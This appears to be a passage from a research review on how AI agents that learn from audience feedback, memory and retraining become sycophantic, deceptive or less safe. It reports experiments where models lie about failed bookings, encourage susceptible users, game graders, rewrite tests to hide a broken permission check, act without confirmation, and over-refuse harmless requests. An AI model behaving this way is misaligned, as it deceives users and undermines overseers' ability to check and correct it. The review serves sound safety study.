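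*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for models that retrain on the outputs people pick. Repeated retraining pushes the model towards whatever scores highest with those people, which is good for them if their choices reflect what they need.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds that the audience changes too. In its mathematical model, a user picks one of several outputs, usually one that fits their current tastes. The next version of the model trains on the picks, and the user's tastes then move slightly towards what that version produces. If the model trains on nothing else, an output with a large enough head start eventually crowds out all the others. Any of the outputs can end up in this position, depending on the starting conditions.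 By then the user's tastes match that output, so a survey would find a satisfied audience.

The remedy in their theory is to mix in a fixed set of reference data at every round. In the engagement example, if half of each round's posts came from a fixed, even mix of the two styles, the update would be

$$s_{t+1} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1.5\,s_t}{1+0.5\,s_t}$$

and the sensational share would level off at about 59%. If only a fifth came from the fixed mix, it would level off at about 76%. The owner can therefore limit the drift, but has to decide in advance what a good mix looks like, which the audience's reactions can't settle. A small amount of real data also fails to protect a model against hostile raters, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found with image generators.

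### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and described in two accounts published within about a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

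OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account more specifically attributes it to a combination of changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

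Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 70% of the total and the ratings for 30%, the honest answer wins 0.71 to 0.62. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that tests the changes separately. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody has shown how much.

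The update did well in automated evaluations, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update. User approval therefore counted twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the training had worked. A model that has learned to be liked will do well in an A/B test that measures whether people like it.

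By Sunday 27 April, staff had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users try new versions early;
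- announce even small updates;
- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

The company corrected the fault within days because people were watching for complaints and could override the ratings. An unsupervised agent that measured its success by approval would have had no reason to correct it.

### Seven-day trials at Meta

Meta has used audience data with more apparent success. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. In seven-day live A/B tests, seven of those eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in what the company calls breadth and up to 19.4% in depth. The characters also got better at following instructions, from 59.2% to 84.8%.

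Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and marked faults such as needless refusals and stock phrases. The company also filtered the comparisons so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer replies for their length or number of emojis. It tried five signals from users, including "love" reactions and written feedback, but used only two to select training examples: whether the user carried on chatting within ten minutes, and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that user signals were noisy even after extensive filtering, and they say it is an open question how to use them well in reinforcement learning.

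These controlled trials with real people are some of the strongest evidence that an audience's behaviour can help improve an agent. But they measured engagement, and a week is too short to show whether people were glad of the time they spent. Somebody who chats for longer might be enjoying the conversation or might be lonely and unable to stop.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured harm alongside success. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, short campaign speeches from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be as persuasive as possible, or to get the most likes, while staying faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training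 and another 1,024 for testing.

For each source text, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning makes the majority's favourite, along with the reasoning that led to it, more likely in future and discards the other message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. With $a$ for the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the messages, $m^*$ for the winner and $t_i$ for the thoughts of audience member $i$, text feedback minimises

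$$L = -\log \pi(m^* \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Setting and model | Win rate after training | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
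| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts became more common in both models. Overall, problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter while the posts became more popular, so audience approval doesn't always push a model towards falsehood.

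The checking model counted a post as disinformation only if it contained numbers that weren't in the source. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model gave no figure, the model trained by rejection fine-tuning correctly wrote "at least 78", and the one trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died. The check caught that error, but would have missed a misleading post with no numbers. In sales, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material.

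The abstract gives a more dramatic impression than the detailed results. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method. The 188.6% rise is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a serious change for a news account, but a reader who saw only the percentage might think most of the posts were false.

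### How far simulated audiences stand for real ones

The audience members in the main experiment had short biographies. The two examples El and Zou print are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. To see whether the biographies affected the results, they repeated the whole experiment with audience members defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

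The trained models won at least as convincingly with this second audience, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18.0%, and populism in elections by 19.3%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77.4% with text feedback but fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning. The type of harm an audience encourages seems to depend on who is in it, so a creator can't assume that the social media results apply to their own followers.

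El and Zou also tested one result on people by showing 38 paid participants pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the 55.9% the simulation had predicted. Each participant made about 25 choices, but the statistical test treats all 925 as independent, so the result is somewhat less certain than it looks.

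This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can predict which of two pitches people prefer. It is weaker evidence about harm, because El and Zou didn't test whether people preferred the false pitches in particular, and they ran no such check for elections or social media. Unlike the participants, real followers can look up a claim, complain when the product arrives, or stop following an account that has misled them. El and Zou acknowledge that people who penalise made-up facts might reduce the problem, but how much depends on how often followers check, which a single choice between two texts can't measure.

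### Susceptible users

An average can also hide harm to a few people. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told it about urges to take drugs or steal and rated it highly for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

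The researchers then made only 2% of the users in that second setting susceptible. The rest were independent people who rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. This gets the highest possible reward because each group receives what it likes. Someone who sampled a few dozen conversations would probably see nothing wrong, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

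Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

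No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the descriptions of susceptible users to suggest gullibility. Current models are also far more capable than Llama-3-8B. The experiment is best read as showing that ratings can produce this behaviour, and it gives no estimate of how often they do.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a related effect that arose without any ratings. Models trained to sound warm made more factual errors, with error rates rising by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and about 11 points when users included their own beliefs in the question. Fans tend to reward warmth, so an agent that learns from their reactions could become less accurate while seeming only to become more polite.

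### Models that learn to please their grader

An agent might also learn the more general lesson of working out what the scorer rewards and providing it. The usual tests can't detect this when the scorer rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the scorer's preferences from the developer's. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

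A copy made late in the training run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewards. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

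These results come from coding tasks with automatic graders and no audience. Højmark and colleagues also say that a model might follow its grader in one kind of task and not in another. If the finding does extend to audiences, the agent's followers would be its grader. A baking agent of this kind would warn about allergens only as long as it expected fans to approve of the warnings. Cursor's reward hacks show that a model can exploit a score without any beliefs about who is scoring it, but a model with such beliefs could apply them to a scoring system that is new to it.

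### When an agent trains on its own posts

A busy agent soon produces more text than its followers do. If its owner trains the next version on text from the account, much of that text will be the agent's own.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when each generation of a language model is trained on the previous generation's output. They trained a very small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole data set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about churches, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers call this degradation model collapse.

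Rare material disappears first, because each generation learns from a limited sample. Suppose 1% of a baking account's posts are about rye bread and each new version trains on 100 posts from the last one. The chance that none of them mentions rye is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

and once a version has stopped writing about rye, later versions have no examples from which to relearn it. Small errors also build up, because each generation treats the previous one's mistakes as facts.

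Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that the collapse comes from discarding earlier data. They trained a series of small models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the original ones and all the earlier generations' output.

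Their mathematics explains the difference in a simplified case. Each generation adds some error, and the total after $n$ generations grows in proportion to

$$\underbrace{1+1+\dots+1}_{\text{replace}} = n \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2}}_{\text{accumulate}} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

If each new batch of data replaces the earlier data, a hundred generations add a hundred times as much error as one. They add less than twice as much if the earlier data is kept, because each new batch is then a smaller share of the total.

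Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and other work in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), however, notes later analyses in which severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and collapse may be milder in realistic training.

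Reviewing a model's output before training on it seems to help less than one might expect. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), four families of coding models retrained on their own programs for five rounds, and all of them ended with lower scores than they started with. Filtering the programs through an outside check or the model's own review changed how far the scores fell, but no method reliably prevented the fall.

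Most creators' agents never retrain their weights, so model collapse in this sense doesn't apply to them. An agent like Leatherman's, which consults its own successful posts before choosing new ideas, is closer to a fixed model that keeps reprocessing its own text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* treats this as a different process from model collapse, and sentence variety can increase under it. Such an agent could still become repetitive, as in the engagement example, because it keeps choosing from what has already done well.

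The sensible precaution for an agent that retrains is to include the original human-written material in every round of training. This protects variety but doesn't improve the audience's choices. If there is little of that material compared with the posts that fans select, the agent can retain the ability to write about a subject fans rarely choose, such as rye bread, but hardly ever do so.

### Better signals

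Delayed outcomes, such as whether the cake rose or whether a follower is still there in six months, are closer to what an audience needs than likes are. Suppose that each sensational post in the earlier example makes 0.5% of the remaining followers leave, and accurate posts make nobody leave. After 100 sensational posts, about 61% of the followers remain. The engagement rate is still 6%, so it doesn't show the loss, but for every 100 original followers the agent now gets 3.6 reactions per post, compared with the four it would have got from accurate posts.

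OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same reasoning. But when a result takes months to arrive, it is hard to tell which action caused it, as Patel pointed out about elections and new businesses.

Stated preferences are quicker to collect. The owner can ask followers what they want from the account before the agent has had much time to change their tastes. OpenAI's plan to let users choose among several personalities is a version of this. But few followers answer surveys, and some will ask for serious articles and then read gossip. The survey answer may not always be the truer one, since people sometimes say what they think they ought to want.

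Corrections show what to fix, which is why Wang and colleagues' hints and Snowflake's approved lessons both draw on them. But people can only correct faults they notice. The users in the booking experiment couldn't see the error message, so they rewarded the lie. Customers would also rarely correct a service agent that gave them refunds too freely.

An owner can combine the signals, for example by letting likes decide which cakes to feature but giving no reward to any post that fails a fact-check. In the engagement example, a check that rejected more than a third of the sensational posts and none of the accurate ones would bring the average reward for sensational posts below 4%, and the drift would reverse. The agent might then learn to write the kind of sensational post that passes, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, so the owner would need to keep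 reading a sample of the posts that passed.

### A field trial

A randomised trial on real accounts could settle much of the dispute. The organisers would recruit a few hundred accounts on similar subjects, give them all the same agent, and randomly assign each to one of three groups. The agent would stay unchanged in the first group, learn from likes, replies and shares in the second, and learn from corrections, surveys and whether followers stayed in the third. The underlying model would have to stay the same throughout the trial, which should last at least six months so that followers had time to get bored or leave.

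Engagement would be one of several results measured. Fact-checkers who didn't know which group a post came from would count false claims. Followers would answer questions about what they had learned, whether they had acted on it, and whether they regretted the time they spent. The organisers would also need to examine private replies separately for people who seemed lonely, ill or easily led, because an average across all followers could hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

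The trial would have to be large. If 2% of the unchanged agents' posts contained a false claim, detecting a rise to 4% by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 1,140 independent posts per group. Posts from one account resemble one another, so the real number would be higher, and the trial would need many accounts instead of a few busy ones. It would also need a rule for stopping early, because it would test whether an agent harms the people who follow it. Williams and colleagues gave cost and ethics as their reasons for not using real users. A company such as Meta already runs the necessary A/B tests, and would mainly have to make them longer and measure more than engagement.

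If the agents that learned from likes gained followers and stayed as accurate as the unchanged agents, the critics' main prediction would be wrong for accounts of that kind. If they gained reactions but made more false claims, El and Zou's result would hold outside the simulation. The third group would show whether better signals prevent that increase in false claims, and how much engagement an owner loses by using them.

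## Whether safe behaviour survives accumulated experience

An agent can become less safe even when its feedback is good and its users mean well. Suppose the baking agent spends six months learning from ordinary questions about cakes, its owner rewards only accurate posts, and nobody asks it for anything dangerous. It may then refuse dangerous requests less reliably than it did at release, even though it has never seen an example of obeying one. Several groups have tested the effect of harmless experience since 2025, and most found that it made agents less safe. The loss ranges from almost nothing in one recent model to most of the agent's caution in others, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulated tasks.

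### Memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests memory, tools, workflow and weights separately. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-updating that leads to unintended harm.

To test the effect of memory, they used a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent went through three rounds of fixing software bugs and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its input, while keeping the model's weights the same. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

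In a second memory experiment, agents repeated actions that had earned high ratings even when those actions didn't suit the new situation. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a new request. A customer service agent whose history linked refunds with high ratings would offer a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, favoured past ratings over the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often such patterns arise in practice.

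In one experiment, a service agent built up its own history over 100 simulated conversations and was tested after every ten. It behaved steadily through the test at round 50, so an owner who checked it then would have found nothing wrong, but its safety had collapsed by the test at round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

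To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. An agent could write a tool in the first task, for example to unpack an archive file, and reuse it in the second, where a flaw might do damage, for example on an archive built to overwrite a system file. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of this is ordinary insecure programming that a model would produce even if it saved no tools, but a saved tool repeats its flaw every time the agent uses it. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time.

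The workflow experiment began with a single step in which a model wrote an answer. An automatic search then looked for the arrangement of steps that scored best on programming problems. After 20 rounds, it had settled on three separate attempts followed by a step that combined them or chose among them. This looks harmless, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to favour detailed answers, and a refusal contains little detail. If each attempt had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the attempts were independent, all three would be refusals only

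$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the time, which is close to the observed rate. (Attempts at the same request usually resemble one another, so the close match is partly luck.) A baking agent that drafted three replies and posted the most helpful-looking one could lose some of its caution in the same way.

### Why harmless experience makes agents act

Misleading ratings can explain the refunds but not the behaviour of the coding agent, which had learned only how to repair software. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in seven models without changing their weights. The agents did harmless tasks on copies of shopping sites and forums or in a simulated home. The system stored procedures from these tasks and later put the three most relevant ones in the agent's input. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks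 and counted how many they carried out.

The share rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's increase is a difference of only six tasks, so it could be partly chance. The consistency across models and benchmarks is stronger evidence than any single figure.

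Stored experience also makes the input longer, and long inputs can make a model perform worse regardless of their content. To test whether length explained the change, Zhao and colleagues removed the experience and expanded the agent's general instructions to match its average length. They compared this with a memory that kept growing as the agent worked. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART tasks with no experience, 51% with it, and 38% with the longer instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. Length alone therefore explains little or none of the change. The test may slightly exaggerate the difference, because the added instructions included clarifications and constraints that could have made the models more careful. Irrelevant text of the same length would have avoided this problem. With the longer instructions, Claude carried out fewer harmful household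 tasks than it had at the start (26.8% compared with 30.1%).

Annotators then read the cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the experience had supplied steps to follow. Some were general, such as finding an object, picking it up and putting it somewhere. Others, such as lighting something, were harmless in the original task but dangerous in the new one. A memory that consists only of completed tasks has no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more of these harmless examples made GPT-4o less safe.

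In a minority of cases, the experience had corrected a formatting mistake that previously stopped the agent from completing the harmful task. These made up 38.9% of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's earlier "safety" in these cases was partly incompetence. This is less alarming as a sign of changing values, but the harm to a user would be the same.

When Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and stored the refusals, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose much less, even if the memory also included harmful tasks the agent had completed. But the agent finished fewer harmless tasks, because it had become more likely to refuse them. A baking agent that remembered refusing to recommend an unsafe canning method might start refusing questions about jam.

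### When permission for one task becomes a rule

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested newer models on a situation that any busy owner could create. An agent doing a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, asked for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received the note and a much more serious task. Records it could inspect gave a good reason to check with the user first, and the researchers counted how often it went ahead without asking. The table gives the results for 100 everyday situations involving matters such as money, housing and privacy.

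| Model | Unsafe actions without memory | Unsafe actions with its own note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% |

Part of the problem was that the agents overgeneralised when they wrote their notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", and did not limit this to clean-up chores. A judging model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction behind them. Agents also overgeneralised when they read accurate records. Given the full transcript of the original chore, Sonnet 4.6 still acted unsafely in 34% of the everyday situations.

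Readable memory therefore protects an owner less than one might hope. Notes that the judge rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. An owner who checked the file for dangerous rules could easily approve a note that is almost as harmful as the worst.

Emotional conversations had similar effects. Some users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. With its notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when the user had written it, up from 21%, and it missed more errors in the user's maths. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. After those conversations, Opus 4.7 reported non-existent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An agent that keeps notes on its fans could become too lenient or too critical in the same way, even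 if the fans were only being honest about how they felt.

Another experiment is relevant to the claim that agents can maintain themselves. Over ten sessions, agents repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right solution. They then encountered a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers an administrator's rights. In 82% of attempts, Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory. Most often, the agents rewrote the expected answer to match the faulty one. An agent that controls its own tests could therefore report that it was working correctly while hiding a serious defect. A gate like Lonkar's, which keeps the tests out of the agent's reach, would prevent this particular failure.

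Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, was the least affected in most of these tests, which suggests that better models may largely solve the problem. However, newer models were not always less affected. On a benchmark of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, notes from the same repair sessions raised the cheating rate by four percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 points, from 29% to 74%, for the newer Opus 4.8. Fable 5's rate rose from 18% to 19%.

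Liang and colleagues studied mostly one family of models, and they designed the serious tasks to expose this failure. The agent's memory held little besides the crucial note. When they added unrelated facts about the user (up to about 2,300 characters) before the agent wrote its note, Sonnet 4.6's average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, because fewer of its notes stated a general rule. The other Claude models they tested this way showed no consistent improvement.

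### What further training does to refusals

Retraining can weaken safety even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ measure a model's error on its current training material and $L_{\text{safe}}$ measure how badly it handles requests that it ought to refuse. A small training step of size $\eta$ reduces the first, and changes the second by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}}$$

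Each $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the weights that would increase that error fastest. Training on the task also improves safety if the two directions agree, but if they conflict, the product is negative and the model gets worse at handling dangerous requests.

Shao and colleagues tested models trained on problems they had written themselves, and a computer-use agent that had chosen its own exercises. All of them became less safe. In two 200-step training runs, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the service agent. The computer-use agent lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. However, several of the other models started as base models, which had not had the usual training to refuse requests, so their results are weaker evidence about a commercial model whose developer has put months of work into its refusals.

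Narrow training can also change a model's general character, as in the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier. In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. One plausible explanation is that training a model to do something also strengthens the character traits that make the act likely, so a model trained to write treacherous code becomes more treacherous in other ways.

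Harmless data can have side effects of this kind too. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites research from January 2026 in which ordinary training for helpfulness damaged models' judgement about which private information belongs in which setting. This training is closer to what an audience-trained agent would go through, since fans reward helpfulness. But neither experiment used an audience, so we still don't know how much an agent's character would change after months of training on real followers.

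### Results that look better

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, found little harm from ordinary experience. They ran four agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, with several methods for turning past work into written skills. After 18 learning tasks, they cleared everything except the skills and gave each agent three harmless tasks. The agents did something harmful in an average of 13.1% of these final tasks when half of the learning tasks had been malicious, compared with 1.5% when all of them had been harmless.

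This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to do harmful things, while Mao and colleagues gave them harmless jobs and looked for harm that nobody had requested. An agent could become more likely to obey a harmful request without starting to misbehave on its own. Most messages to a baking account are harmless, so Mao and colleagues' low figure is probably the better guide to an agent's behaviour on an ordinary day. Zhao and colleagues' high figures are probably the better guide to what it would do if somebody asked for something dangerous.

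The low average of 1.5% may not hold for every system. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a separate test of two of the combinations recorded harm in 16.0% of the final tasks before the agents had encountered any malicious ones.

Das and colleagues report that self-updating personal assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while matching assistants that couldn't update themselves failed none. The researchers had searched for sequences of tasks in which only the self-updating assistants failed, so 43.9% is not an estimate of how often agents fail. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the self-updating assistants failed 32% of the time and the others 24%. This difference of eight percentage points is a fairer indication of what self-updating added, although these attempts also came from a search for failures.

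The design of an agent's memory strongly affects how safely it behaves as experience accumulates. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave AI office assistants up to about 4,000 simulated interactions at a medical practice or a university. They tested eight kinds of memory on questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Assistants that searched widely through old material made more and more memory-related mistakes, such as giving one patient's details to another, until they failed on 30–50% of the questions. An assistant that recalled only recent interactions kept failing on about 10–20%, however long it had worked. It also forgot older interactions, though, and an agent that forgets everything after a week can't learn much from its audience.

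### Defences that researchers have tested

The simplest defence is an extra instruction. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. In the workflow experiment, the final step included an instruction to pay attention to safety. Both instructions helped, but neither restored the agent's original level of safety.

| Experiment | Before learning | After learning | With the extra instruction |
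|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

After one model updated its weights through self-training, a short round of safety training raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An instruction to check outside code for danger worked better, raising one model's refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, though it still accepted nearly a third.

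Safety guidelines work less well when the agent has to take several steps. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), where agents began with misleading memories, guidelines reduced the first-round failure rate from 76.2% to 55.5% when the agents answered questions, but made no useful difference when the agents carried out workflows.

SafeEvolve, the defence by Mao and colleagues mentioned earlier, retires skills with unsafe results. A critic also checks each new skill for unsafe steps, a second component deletes or narrows those steps, and the library search favours low-risk skills. In tests with malicious learning tasks, this cut later harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. But it also reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed in the new session from 53.3% to 40.7%, because the deletions sometimes removed steps they needed. A gentler version tests each repaired skill on harmless work before accepting it.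 This resulted in 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion, a much better balance for most owners.

Other defences monitor the agent while it works. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for risks the model has identified but not addressed. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It was least effective against faulty tools, where it caught 54.8%, because an agent's reasoning can be sound even when the tool it runs has a hidden defect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues check the retrieved memories before the agent replies. Their monitor caught 97–98% of the cases that would have led to a violation, but roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. That may be tolerable if a warning only makes the agent answer without its memory.

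Learning can also directly support an agent's safety. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a system that turns experience into safety rules and trains a separate guard to judge risks. Over 1,024 episodes, it had about 10% fewer unsafe outcomes than the strongest rival and completed about 12% more tasks. Because the rival was also a learning system, the comparison doesn't establish that the agent stayed as safe as it was at release. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a different system from Mao and colleagues' system of the same name. It updates an agent's written safeguards and weights together, and its developers also report better safety with no loss of ability. These results make it hard to argue that learning must erode safety, but both systems were designed to make safety one of the things the agent learns. A creator who installs an ordinary memory tool has not done this.

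### From benchmarks to months of use

Dangerous situations are far more common in a benchmark than on most accounts. If one in 1,000 messages to a public agent asked for something harmful, 100,000 messages would include 100 harmful requests, and a rise in compliance from 17% to 23% would mean six more harmful responses. If one in 1,000 of the agent's own actions had a hidden reason to check with the owner, the number of unsafe actions in 100,000 would rise from less than one to 79 for Sonnet 4.6 with its note. The expected harm depends on these frequencies as much as on the benchmark scores. The frequencies used here are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for public accounts.

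Most of the experiments are also short. Zhao and colleagues ran one agent for more than 800 learning steps, and its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to just over 55%. In their shorter runs, the rate rose mostly early on and then levelled off. If this pattern holds generally, months of harmless use might do only a little more damage than the first weeks. But the service agent's collapse at round 60 suggests that a single unlucky conversation could cause a collapse at any time.

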